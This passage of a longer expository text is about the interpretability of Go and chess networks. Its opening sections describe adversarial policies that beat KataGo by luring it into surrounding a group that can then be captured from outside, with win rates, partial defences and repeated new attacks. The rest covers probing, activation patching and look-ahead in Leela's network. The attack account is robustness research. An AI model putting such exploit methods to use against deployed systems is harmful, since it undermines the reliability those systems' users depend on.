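A much more serious gap appeared in Go. Players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A group with no liberties is captured. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it and dead if it cannot escape capture. Judging which groups are alive is one of the first skills beginners learn.

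Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The program learned by a version of AlphaZero's method, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies during search, but it had no access to the network's weights.

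The first adversary used passing to end the game early, when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured it, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the network without search. With 4,096 visits (simulations of the tree search) per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but it lost 97.3% of its games against this adversary. It lost 82% with a million visits per move and 72% with ten million, in 50 games each.

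The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs and ranked as a novice on a public server. To beat KataGo, it first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that link up into a large ring, which the adversary then slowly surrounds from outside. KataGo could save the ring with simple moves, which Wang and colleagues think someone with a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere until the capture is unavoidable. For most of the game, KataGo's value output puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

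The trick does not depend on exact sequences of moves. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero (a Go program, not the chess engine Leela) and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without having trained against either.

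More search corrects some of these mistakes. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it preferred a winning move in eight of them. In five harder positions, a billion visits were not enough. The fault is therefore in the network, and the hand-written search only partly makes up for it.

### What KataGo's network computes about a living group

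Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself causes the mistake by making pairs of nearly identical positions. Changing or moving a stone or two broke the ring without changing which groups were alive, how many liberties they had or which moves were best. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently. Whatever state the network uses to evaluate a group therefore responds to something that doesn't affect whether the group will live.

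The researchers also compared the activations for these pairs. Each of KataGo's layers has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation for every point of the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the ring and the broken ring. The researchers found nothing comparable in earlier layers, or between two boards on which the ring was already broken. The same channels also changed in a later version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions. These are only correlations, but they make the channels good candidates for activation patching.

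David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested how the mistake might arise. A convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring points, so a network could learn to count a group's liberties by passing messages from stone to stone. Each stone adds its own liberties to the number it receives from one neighbour and passes the total to the next. This gives the right answer for a chain of stones that has ends or branches like a tree, but in a ring the message returns to its starting point and the network counts the same liberties again. A ring with three liberties would seem to have six after two circuits, so a group about to be captured would look safe.

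Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in a thousand games, so the shortcut would barely affect the network's results in training. A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right, but he had not traced the calculation in the network's weights.

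The hypothesis could also explain the strange channels in layer 26, which change whenever a ring is present. A running total that grows too large in a ring would change when the ring breaks, even if no part of the network had the function of detecting rings. This would reconcile the channels with the claim in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) that the best Go programs fail to represent rings as such.

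### Repairs that fixed only some rings

Since December 2022, some of KataGo's training games have started from positions with rings, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Further training, however, produced new versions of the attack, and in one game the ring was in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in which any point on the board can exchange information with any other in a single layer. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. The adversary differs in most rows because each defence required a new or retrained one.

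| Network under attack | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer, no defence | 65,536 | 78% |

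All these attacks used rings, which differed in size, location and the stones inside them. The differences matter little to people, who find each version about equally easy to defend against. A player who understands why one ring is in danger can apply the lesson to the rest. KataGo's network learned to handle the rings it had trained on but remained vulnerable to others, so it seems to have learned many particular cases without learning the general rule.

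The transformer's defeat is a problem for part of Wu's explanation. If the mistake came only from passing information between neighbours, a transformer should have avoided it. But the transformer lost 2.5% of its games (at 512 visits) even to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with the same blind spots.

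Evidence from Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, makes both conclusions less certain. They trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. One was purely convolutional and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 of the adversary's games, the attack succeeded with a probability of 70.44% against the first network and 23.91% against the second. A network can therefore have this weakness without self-play, and its design does seem to make a difference. Large rings are rare in human games too, so the scarce-data part of Wu's explanation fits all these results best.

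Networks also often misjudge ladders, which human beginners learn to read early. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome depends on what stones lie at the far end. KataGo's developer had to add a hand-written ladder calculation to the network's input. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that exploits the rule that a move may not repeat an earlier board position, and it doesn't involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it evaluates the position as if it could make a recapture that this rule forbids. The network fails to take proper account of the rule even though its input marks moves that the rule makes illegal.

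### Chess from shuffled starting positions

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network's concepts depend on familiar positions. It uses Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each side's back row before the game, so memorised openings are useless but ideas such as control of the centre still apply.

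The network Ju and colleagues describe is a transformer with 270 million weights. It plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search, but drops towards amateur level at Chess960. It is neither AlphaZero nor Leela, and they note that it learned from games that Stockfish 16 had evaluated. Any resemblance between its concepts and human ones could have come through Stockfish, so we can learn little from the results about what self-play alone produces.

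Lomasov and colleagues used six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). For ordinary chess, they took positions from a published set of 1,500 strategic puzzles. For Chess960, strong players labelled 240 new positions, 40 for each concept. The researchers then trained three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network.

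Probes based on a sparse direction, which Schut and colleagues had also looked for, were right in 77% to 86% of ordinary chess positions. When the researchers trained these probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, accuracy was 71% to 77%. It fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. The paper describes the overall drop as 10–20%, but its detailed results for the three kinds of probe show drops of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points.

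Accuracy varied more between layers than between standard chess and Chess960. It was mostly between 70% and 85% in layers 2 and 5 and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15, where the lowest results were no better than chance. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this decline as a change from human-like to "alien" representations, and take the drop on Chess960 as a sign that the network memorised patterns instead of learning principles.

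Both interpretations go further than the evidence. The main results include no probe on the raw board, so high scores in the early layers may reflect only information already in the input. Low scores in the later layers may mean that the network has used the information and no longer needs it in the same form. The drop on Chess960 may come from the probes, which were trained on ordinary positions and could fail to transfer even if the network's concept carries over. Probes trained and tested only on Chess960 did no better overall, but they had only 240 training positions.

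Memorised patterns probably explain part of the network's weak play at Chess960. But people who switch to Chess960 also lose the benefit of their opening knowledge, and the study did not measure how much worse they become at recognising the same six concepts. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a fall of 4 or 11 points is unusual.

### A different concept, a faulty one or none

One simple argument against crediting Go programs with concepts is based on the ring attack. Anyone who knows what it means for a group to be alive can see that the ring is in danger. KataGo's network can't detect this, so on this argument it never had the concept, and its usual success must depend on something else.

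KataGo's success would be hard to explain, however, if it had nothing like the concept of a living group. It beats professionals in games that depend on which groups live. Its mistakes about rings also follow a pattern, appearing when a ring closes and mostly disappearing when one stone breaks it. This regularity suggests that the network has a definite way of judging groups, which works for nearly all shapes but fails for rings.

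Perhaps the network has a different concept and applies it correctly. If Wu is right, some state in KataGo might stand for the total that results from passing liberty counts along a group. That total is large in a ring, so the state would be accurate, and only people who translate it as "number of liberties" would find a mistake. This is the problem from the section on misrepresentation, that we can remove any error by giving a state a broad enough meaning.

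This defence is weaker for KataGo's outputs. The value output stands for the result of the game because that is what it is trained to predict, so a 99% chance of winning just before an unavoidable loss is a bad prediction. KataGo is also trained to predict which player will own each point of the board at the end. A state that helps to predict ownership has the function of tracking which groups will survive, even if it works by adding up liberties. On this account, the network has a faulty version of the human concept, and the fault explains why it loses. This is less clear for states in the middle of the network, because large rings were so rare that training did little to favour states that track "alive" over states that track "seems alive by this count".

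Human perception has faults of the same kind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The illusion shows that the visual system estimates length by a method that arrowheads can upset, much as a ring upsets KataGo's evaluation, but nobody concludes from this that people have no concept of length. A 2023 study by Veerabadran and colleagues, which Tseng and colleagues cite, found that subtle changes of the kind used to mislead image-recognition programs also influence human perception.

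The comparison with illusions doesn't extend to how errors are corrected. Someone who measures the lines knows they are equal, even though they still look unequal, and won't bet that one is longer. KataGo's closest counterpart to measuring is its search, which sometimes corrects the network's evaluation. But the network's weights don't change during play, so the correction lasts only for that game, and the network will misjudge the same ring in the next one. A person can also use one way of judging to correct another, for example by working out which stones the opponent can capture when a position merely looks safe. KataGo's network has shown no sign of doing this with rings.

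The contest was also unequal in a way that makes human players look better by comparison. The adversary trained for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single graphics processor, against an opponent that could not learn from its losses and whose network it could consult at will. Nobody has tested a human grandmaster under those conditions, and a frozen copy of one might have strange blind spots too. These conditions make it less surprising that KataGo has a weakness, but they do not explain why a novice can see it, or why the network kept losing to new rings after training on so many others.

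## Looking ahead inside a single pass through the network

A chess engine can find a knight sacrifice by searching through the moves that follow it. Without search, the network makes only one pass through its layers, starting from the current position. If the moves after the sacrifice affect the network's move probabilities, the network must have computed something about those moves from the current position.

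Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead, meaning that the network considers future moves to decide on its current one. They use "search" only for comparing several lines of play, so a network that represented only the line "sacrifice, capture, checkmate" would be looking ahead without searching.

### Why Leela's network suits the question

The Leela network in these experiments is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It represents each of the 64 squares with a vector of 768 activations, as a language model does with words, and every layer updates these vectors.

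Attention heads move information between squares. In each head, every square has a weight for each of the 64 squares and receives information from them in proportion to those weights. A head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights for a given position, and researchers can cut its direct route from one square to another by setting the corresponding weight to zero. AlphaZero's original convolutional network has no such direct routes.

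The output is also easy to trace, because the network computes each move's score, called a logit, from the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

Programmers built some chess geometry into the network's input. The input for each square includes 64 yes-or-no values that mark which squares at least one type of piece could reach from it in one move. The network did not have to discover that a knight's move connects g6 to h8, but it had to learn how to use that connection.

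The network was trained as AlphaZero was, but on searches that used an earlier network, so it could have learned to anticipate what a search would find. For their experiments, Jenner and colleagues trained it a little further so that it no longer needed the seven preceding positions as input. This extra training did not weaken its play.

The Lichess rating above 2600 mentioned earlier belongs to a program using a slightly smaller Leela network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran the network from these experiments on Lichess and got ratings between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time limit. They had it choose its first five moves partly at random, which may have lowered its ratings. Even without any search, it plays far better than most amateurs.

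### One puzzle in two versions

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the pawn from h7. That opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

They wanted to know whether the network uses information about the rook move when it chooses the knight move. Activation patching tests this in four steps:

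1. Run the network on the puzzle and record its probability for the knight move.
2. Run it on an altered version and save the activations. Here the change is on h6, between h4 and the king, where a piece blocks the rook's check and spoils the sacrifice.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace one square's 768 activations with those saved from the altered version. The later layers then continue as usual.
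4. Measure how far the probability of the knight move falls.

If it falls sharply, that square held information that differed between the two versions and that the later layers used. With 64 squares and 15 layers, each puzzle has 960 possible replacements.

In an early layer, replacing h6 had the largest effect because the two inputs differ only there. In a late layer, replacing g6 had the largest effect, as expected, since the network reads the knight move's score partly from that square. But in the middle layers, the largest effect came from replacing h4, where the rook lands two moves later.

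The choice of altered position matters. If Black could capture the rook in the altered version, many activations would differ for reasons unrelated to the sacrifice. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They looked for changes that cut the network's probability for the correct move to below 10% but hardly affected a much weaker network with 390,000 weights. A change that affects only the stronger network is more likely to concern the later moves.

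### The effect across 22,500 puzzles

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500. They measured each replacement by the fall in the log odds of the correct move:

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

At layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's landing square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average. A move with a probability of 50% has log odds of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. After the replacement they are −1.88, and converting back gives

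p = e^(−1.88) / (1 + e^(−1.88)) = 0.153 / 1.153 ≈ 0.13

The probability therefore falls from 50% to about 13%. The same reduction would lower a move's probability from 90% to about 58%, so the effect on the network's choice depends on the move's initial probability.

For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. The average was 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 37%. The third move's square had more than three times that effect, even though the comparison square was chosen after the fact as the most important of the 61.

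Replacing the landing square of Black's reply had much less effect, even in puzzles where that square differed from the landing square of White's first move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that hiding Black's best reply does not make White's move look worse. They also found the same pattern for the network's value output, which shares its layers with the policy.

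### How the later move reaches the present one

For h4 to affect the knight move, information has to travel from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time and found that one, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

The researchers then set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 18%. This was one of about 1.5 million attention weights the network has for each position. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The single weight mattered less in most other puzzles, so the network must also have other ways to reach the correct move.

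Jenner and colleagues describe this head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the later move. By inspecting attention patterns, the team found that 22 of the 360 heads follow knight moves, 27 follow bishop moves and 29 follow rook moves.

In the example, they would test the rook heads by cutting every route out of h4 except the one to d4, where the rook now stands. The network could still represent the rook's move to h4 but not the effects of a rook on that square. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, such cuts lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Cuts in heads for other piece types, or at a random square, had little effect.

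I find this experiment the most convincing. No rook stands on h4 yet, but the network's choice depended on information travelling from that square along the lines a rook there would control. The importance of h4 by itself could partly reflect a threat in the present position, since a rook on d4 may already be able to go there.

### Reading the later move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. It first predicts the square t₃ on which the move lands, given the landing square t₁ of the first move:

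Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of ( (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c )

Here h_y is the vector of activations on square y, h_t₁ is the vector on the first move's landing square, and the matrices U and V and the constant c are learned in training. The formula scores how well each of the 64 squares matches t₁, much as an attention head does. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from.

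The probe was trained on layer 12 activations from 70% of the puzzles and predicted the third move with 92% accuracy on the rest. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so most of the accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training.

When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on 23,601 solved puzzles chosen by the same criteria, their probe reached 90%. This result and the cuts together show that the network contains information about the later move and uses it.

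### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

The experiments used one in forty puzzles from the original collection. Jenner and colleagues kept a puzzle only if Leela's network gave at least 50% probability to each of the solver's moves and the weaker network gave no more than 10% to any of them. These filters were a sensible way to find look-ahead if it existed, but they mean the experiments can't show how often Leela's network uses it in ordinary games. Jenner and colleagues make no claim about how often it does, and point out that people also judge many positions without calculating.

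The filters kept only puzzles in which the network would play the correct third move, but this did not guarantee the result. The network chose that move in a separate run, after receiving the position in which it was due, so the filters did not require the network to represent the move two turns earlier.

The researchers kept only puzzles the network had solved because they knew which line to look for in those, whereas a network that fails might be following any of many wrong lines. Sandmann and colleagues have since found the same signs of look-ahead in puzzles where the network's final choice is wrong.

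The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved. Where the two squares differed, nearly all the effects were weaker. For L12H12 the comparison reversed, and removing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than removing the single one. The result about one attention weight therefore holds mainly in positions where White gives up a piece and Black takes it.

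### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same network and also looked at the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and tested each group separately.

The results varied a good deal with the type of puzzle. A future move's square generally mattered most when the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved and the player then moved to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. It mattered less when the three moves landed on three different squares, and least when the player recaptured on the square of the opponent's last move. This order held for the third and fifth moves, but less clearly for the seventh.

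Similarly, L12H12 could carry information from the fifth move's square as well as the third's if the moves fitted the right pattern. It mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in longer lines without checkmate. The network seems to use some of the same components at different distances, which would be surprising if it had stored each sequence separately. There were exceptions, and in some groups no single head had much effect.

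Cruz concludes that the network considers up to seven moves, but the evidence for the seventh is much weaker than for the third. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe could predict the move only slightly better than on a network with random weights.

Cruz's probes also detected the opponent's moves, which patching had missed. They identified the landing squares of both sides' moves with high accuracy, though they were less accurate for the opponent's second reply than for the player's move after it. The network therefore contains information about what the opponent will do, even if researchers have not found out how the network uses that information.

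### Calculation or stored patterns

A sceptic could accept all these measurements and still deny that the network calculates. The network may have learned a pattern of a king in the corner, a pawn on h7, a knight that can reach g6 and a rook that can reach h4. The pattern includes h4, so activations there would affect its output, and a probe could read off the rook move. Cruz admits that the experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

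This objection is more about how general the method is than about whether the network looks ahead. A network looks ahead, in the sense defined above, if it stores a pattern containing a later move and uses that move to choose its present one. But if it has to learn thousands of such patterns separately, its ability will be narrower than that of a player who can calculate any short line. The rook heads and the reuse of L12H12 are evidence for a more general method, although general parts can still combine into patterns that work only in familiar positions.

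In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, without search. It got 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles right, 89.0% of mate-in-three puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles. A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both players' turns, which is beyond the distance at which Cruz found clear signs of look-ahead in the older network. BT4 may look further ahead, but its success does not show that it calculates long mates to the end, because it could also find a strong first move without representing the checkmate.

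A longer line of moves does not seem to require a separate layer for each move. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network of a similar design that imitates human players and takes their rating as an input. Litman removed each attention head in turn and calculated the average depth of the heads that affected a move. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted this average towards later layers. The shift was larger for the solutions to mate puzzles than for the best alternative moves, by 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error.

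This is only indirect evidence about Leela, because Maia-3 learned from human games and the measure tracks changes with rating. But it is consistent with the counting networks of Tsilivis and colleagues, which learned to handle many steps in parallel. A network could represent three moves of a line in the same few layers, without making them one at a time on an internal board.

### Two candidate lines

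The evidence so far concerns a single correct line. To find out whether the network also considers alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each first move had to lead to a clear reply and a clear third move, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Out of more than four million puzzles, 609 met these and some further conditions.

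Patching the landing square of the first move in one line (B) made the network more likely to choose the other (A), and the reverse was also true. Patching the landing square of B's third move also often made the network more likely to start A, so what would happen later in one line affected the network's choice between the two.

This does not necessarily mean that the network compares the lines in its layers. Softmax forces the probabilities to sum to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the other moves' probabilities. Suppose moves A and B have equal scores and a probability of 50% each. If removing information about the third move in B's line lowers B's score by 1, A's probability rises to 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, even though A's score has not changed.

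Cruz's results for L12H12 are consistent with this explanation. In the puzzles with two lines, the head carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with no significant exchange between lines. But in a few positions Cruz composed with two different checkmates available, the head connected squares from both lines. Such positions are so rare that none appeared in the Lichess collection, and the network sometimes missed both mates.

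So the network appears to prepare at least two candidate moves, each with some information about what follows, and the output function picks between them by their scores. This limited comparison could be enough to choose well. However, the effects were small, and the four puzzle groups for which Cruz shows patching results contained only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

### Tracing the reasons for rival moves

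Lin and colleagues took a broader approach. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for each part of each layer. Each substitute builds its output from 16,384 simpler units called sparse features, of which at most 30 can be active on any one square. Three chess players rated how consistently features and ordinary neurons responded to the same kind of thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from the attention layers averaged 3.73, other features 4.15, and neurons 2.05.

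To trace why the network favours a move, Lin and colleagues remove each active feature in turn and keep those whose removal changes the move's probability most. They then link two features if removing the earlier one changes the later one by more than a tenth. They call the resulting map of influences from the board to the move a reasoning pathway. The maps are incomplete because the substitutes reproduce the original layers imperfectly, explaining as little as about 60% of the variation in some layers.

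For the knight sacrifice on g6, Lin and colleagues found features for a rook attack from h4 and other features that carry this information to g6. The pathway also included a feature for the h7 pawn's defence of g6, the basis of Black's reply. Jenner and colleagues found the same kind of look-ahead in a Leela network other than BT4, using a different method.

In the main example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture on g7. Searching one move ahead would have found the mate.

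The pathways suggest that the network had much of the information it needed. White's bishop on d3 would protect the queen on h7, and three features carry information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7. Cutting those pathways lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 23.4%. Another feature marks pieces that the opponent's rook defends. It was active on g7 and correctly inactive on h7, since Black's rook on f7 does not protect the h7 pawn. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. The network behaved as if the rook could capture the queen, the same mistake that a false belief about the rook would cause. This is good evidence that the feature represents a defence.

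The obstacle to finding the mate involved a white pawn on g2 that is irrelevant to the mate. The table gives each move's score, with its probability in brackets, in the original position, with the pawn removed from the board, and with only the feature that detects the pawn removed.

| Move | Original | Without the pawn | Without the pawn feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 2.04 (28.8%) | 3.59 (91.7%) | 3.53 (90.6%) |
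| Pawn takes g7, check | 2.26 (35.8%) | −2.29 (0.3%) | −0.79 (1.2%) |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 (26.1%) | −1.42 (0.6%) | −2.24 (0.3%) |

Lin and colleagues think the pawn made the network overrate White's defences and pushed it into "strategic complacency". The scores suggest a less dramatic explanation. Removing the pawn raised the mating move's score by 1.55 but lowered the other two moves' scores by 4.55 and 3.37. Those drops alone would have raised the probability of the mating move to about 74%. A missing g2 pawn exposes White's king, so it makes sense that slower moves would score lower. It is odd, though, that the network ranked an immediate win clearly first only when White's king was in more danger.

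### What is still missing from search

Lin and colleagues also measured the overlap between the pathways for the network's top two moves. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. The average was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. It was 1.63% in positions where the network's output strongly favoured one move and 8.39% where it was more evenly split. Random sets of features overlapped by 0.17%.

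The pathways also had little influence on each other. In positions with a clear favourite, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but those in the rival pathway by only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The network's design probably accounts for some of the separation, because the network computes each move's score from that move's own two squares. When both moves started from the same square, the overlap rose to 13.7%.

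Like Cruz's results, these suggest that the network works on several moves in parallel and that the moves compete mostly at the output. In Monte Carlo tree search, by contrast, a bad result in one line directs the next simulations towards others. Nobody has shown that Leela's network drops one line and takes up another in this way during a single pass.

Search in chess also has to compare the opponent's replies. A sacrifice that wins against one reply but loses to another is a bad move, so a player has to find the opponent's strongest reply. The puzzles in these experiments could hardly test this, because Jenner and colleagues kept only those in which the weaker network gave the expected reply a probability of at least 50%, and Cruz required clear replies in both lines. These filters made the third move predictable enough to look for, but they also removed the positions in which the network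 would have to compare replies. A direct test would use positions with two dangerous replies to the same move and patch the information about each reply separately.

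## When the network finds a move and does not play it

Most of the evidence for look-ahead comes from puzzles that Leela's network solves. Sandmann and colleagues also examined puzzles it gets wrong. In many of them, the correct move ranks first partway through the network but not at the output. Whether this means the network knew the answer and did not use it depends on how we should interpret the activations in the middle layers.

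### Reading a move from every layer

The network normally computes its policy from the activations of its last layer. The logit lens, a method first used on language models, applies the same final calculation to the activations of an earlier layer. This can work because each layer adds its result to the activations it receives, so the activations at layer 8 are in roughly the form that the final calculation takes as input, without the contributions of the later layers.

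Leela's network also rescales its activations after every addition. In simplified form, each step computes

z′ = Norm( α · z + u )

where z is the vector of activations, u is what the step adds, α is a constant and Norm does the rescaling. To read a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues set u to zero in all later steps and kept the rescaling. Each layer has two such steps, attention and then a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.

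*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method gives implausible predictions for some language models, and that even plausible predictions are hard to interpret because the way features are represented changes from layer to layer. The paper proposes training a small translator for each layer to reproduce the model's final output. Sandmann and colleagues decided against this because such translators would tend to hide the disagreements with the final output that they wanted to study.

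They tested the readings by using each one to choose moves in chess games, always without search. The table gives ratings from a tournament among the layers and from games against other programs on Lichess. The 15 layers are numbered 0 to 14.

| Reading taken from | Tournament rating | Lichess rating (rapid) |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
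| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Output (layer 14) | 2268 | 2237 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, slowly until about layer 11, and then steeply, with the last layer alone adding about 600 points. The readings therefore reflect real chess skill, although those from the middle layers produce only beginner-level play.

The move favoured inside the network changes from layer to layer rather than settling gradually on the final answer. In one puzzle the network solves, Black wins by giving up a knight on g3. The reading from the input favours queen moves of any kind, and the early layers favour captures. Layers 9 and 10 favour a check that loses the queen, and layer 12 favours a quiet rook move. The knight sacrifice reaches 49% probability at layer 13 and 88% at the output.

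### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 Lichess puzzles in which the correct first move had the highest probability at some middle layer but not at the output. They call these forgotten puzzles. They also required that the network find the rest of the solution once the first move was played for it. For comparison, they used the 23,601 solved puzzles from their look-ahead tests. Forgotten puzzles also occur in four other Leela networks, but the experiments below used only one network.

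In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. Capturing on h2 loses the queen for too little in return, and retreating to c8 leaves Black far behind.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 66.5% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2 | 23.8% | 23.6% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
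| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

The 45.7% at layer 0 probably has little to do with the checkmate, since the losing capture on h2 also scores well there. It seems to reflect a general preference for captures in the early layers. By layer 12 the network clearly distinguishes between the two captures, which is better evidence that it has computed what follows them. This matters for the whole collection because, with so many layers, a correct move can rank first at one of them for a shallow reason, and this is more likely for captures and checks than for quiet moves.

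Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used on solved puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead was involved. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suited to patching, replacing the activations on the third move's landing square did more damage to the correct move than 95% of replacements on random squares. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

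These results show that look-ahead was present, but not that it had put the correct move in the lead. Another test used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still led at layer 13. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of them when the researchers cut the one weight in head L12H12 that links the third move's square to the first move's square. It lost its lead in 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights instead. Cutting the single weight along with the matching weight in a second head raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. Information may reach the first move's square by other routes, so these figures are minimums. Still, simpler rules could have produced many of the solutions.

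In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gives the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network selects. This does not by itself show that the network recognises the correct move in the puzzle position, because the comparison requires someone to make each move on the board and run the network again. Before any move is made, the value output gives an average win probability of only 21.6%, against 63.0% in solved puzzles. After the correct move, it rises to 75.6%.

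The 21.6% is close to what the network's own move probabilities imply. Sandmann and colleagues multiplied the probability of each legal move by the chance of winning after it and added the results, which gave 23.0%. More than half of that came from the correct move, which had an average probability of 16.9%. Both the policy and the value output therefore imply that the player will probably not win, and neither indicates that the network has found the winning move.

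### A preference for safe moves in the late layers

Among 10,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice in 57% of those where the network finds the correct move but does not play it, compared with 26% of those it solves. In the larger collection of 8,648 such puzzles, the network replaces the correct move with one that neither captures nor gives check in 68.3% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues took this to suggest that the late layers favour safety.

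They measured the preference with the handwritten evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, such as king safety. For a concept c, a layer's preference is the average change in c that its moves would bring about:

Δc = Σ p(m) · ( c(position after m) − c(position now) )

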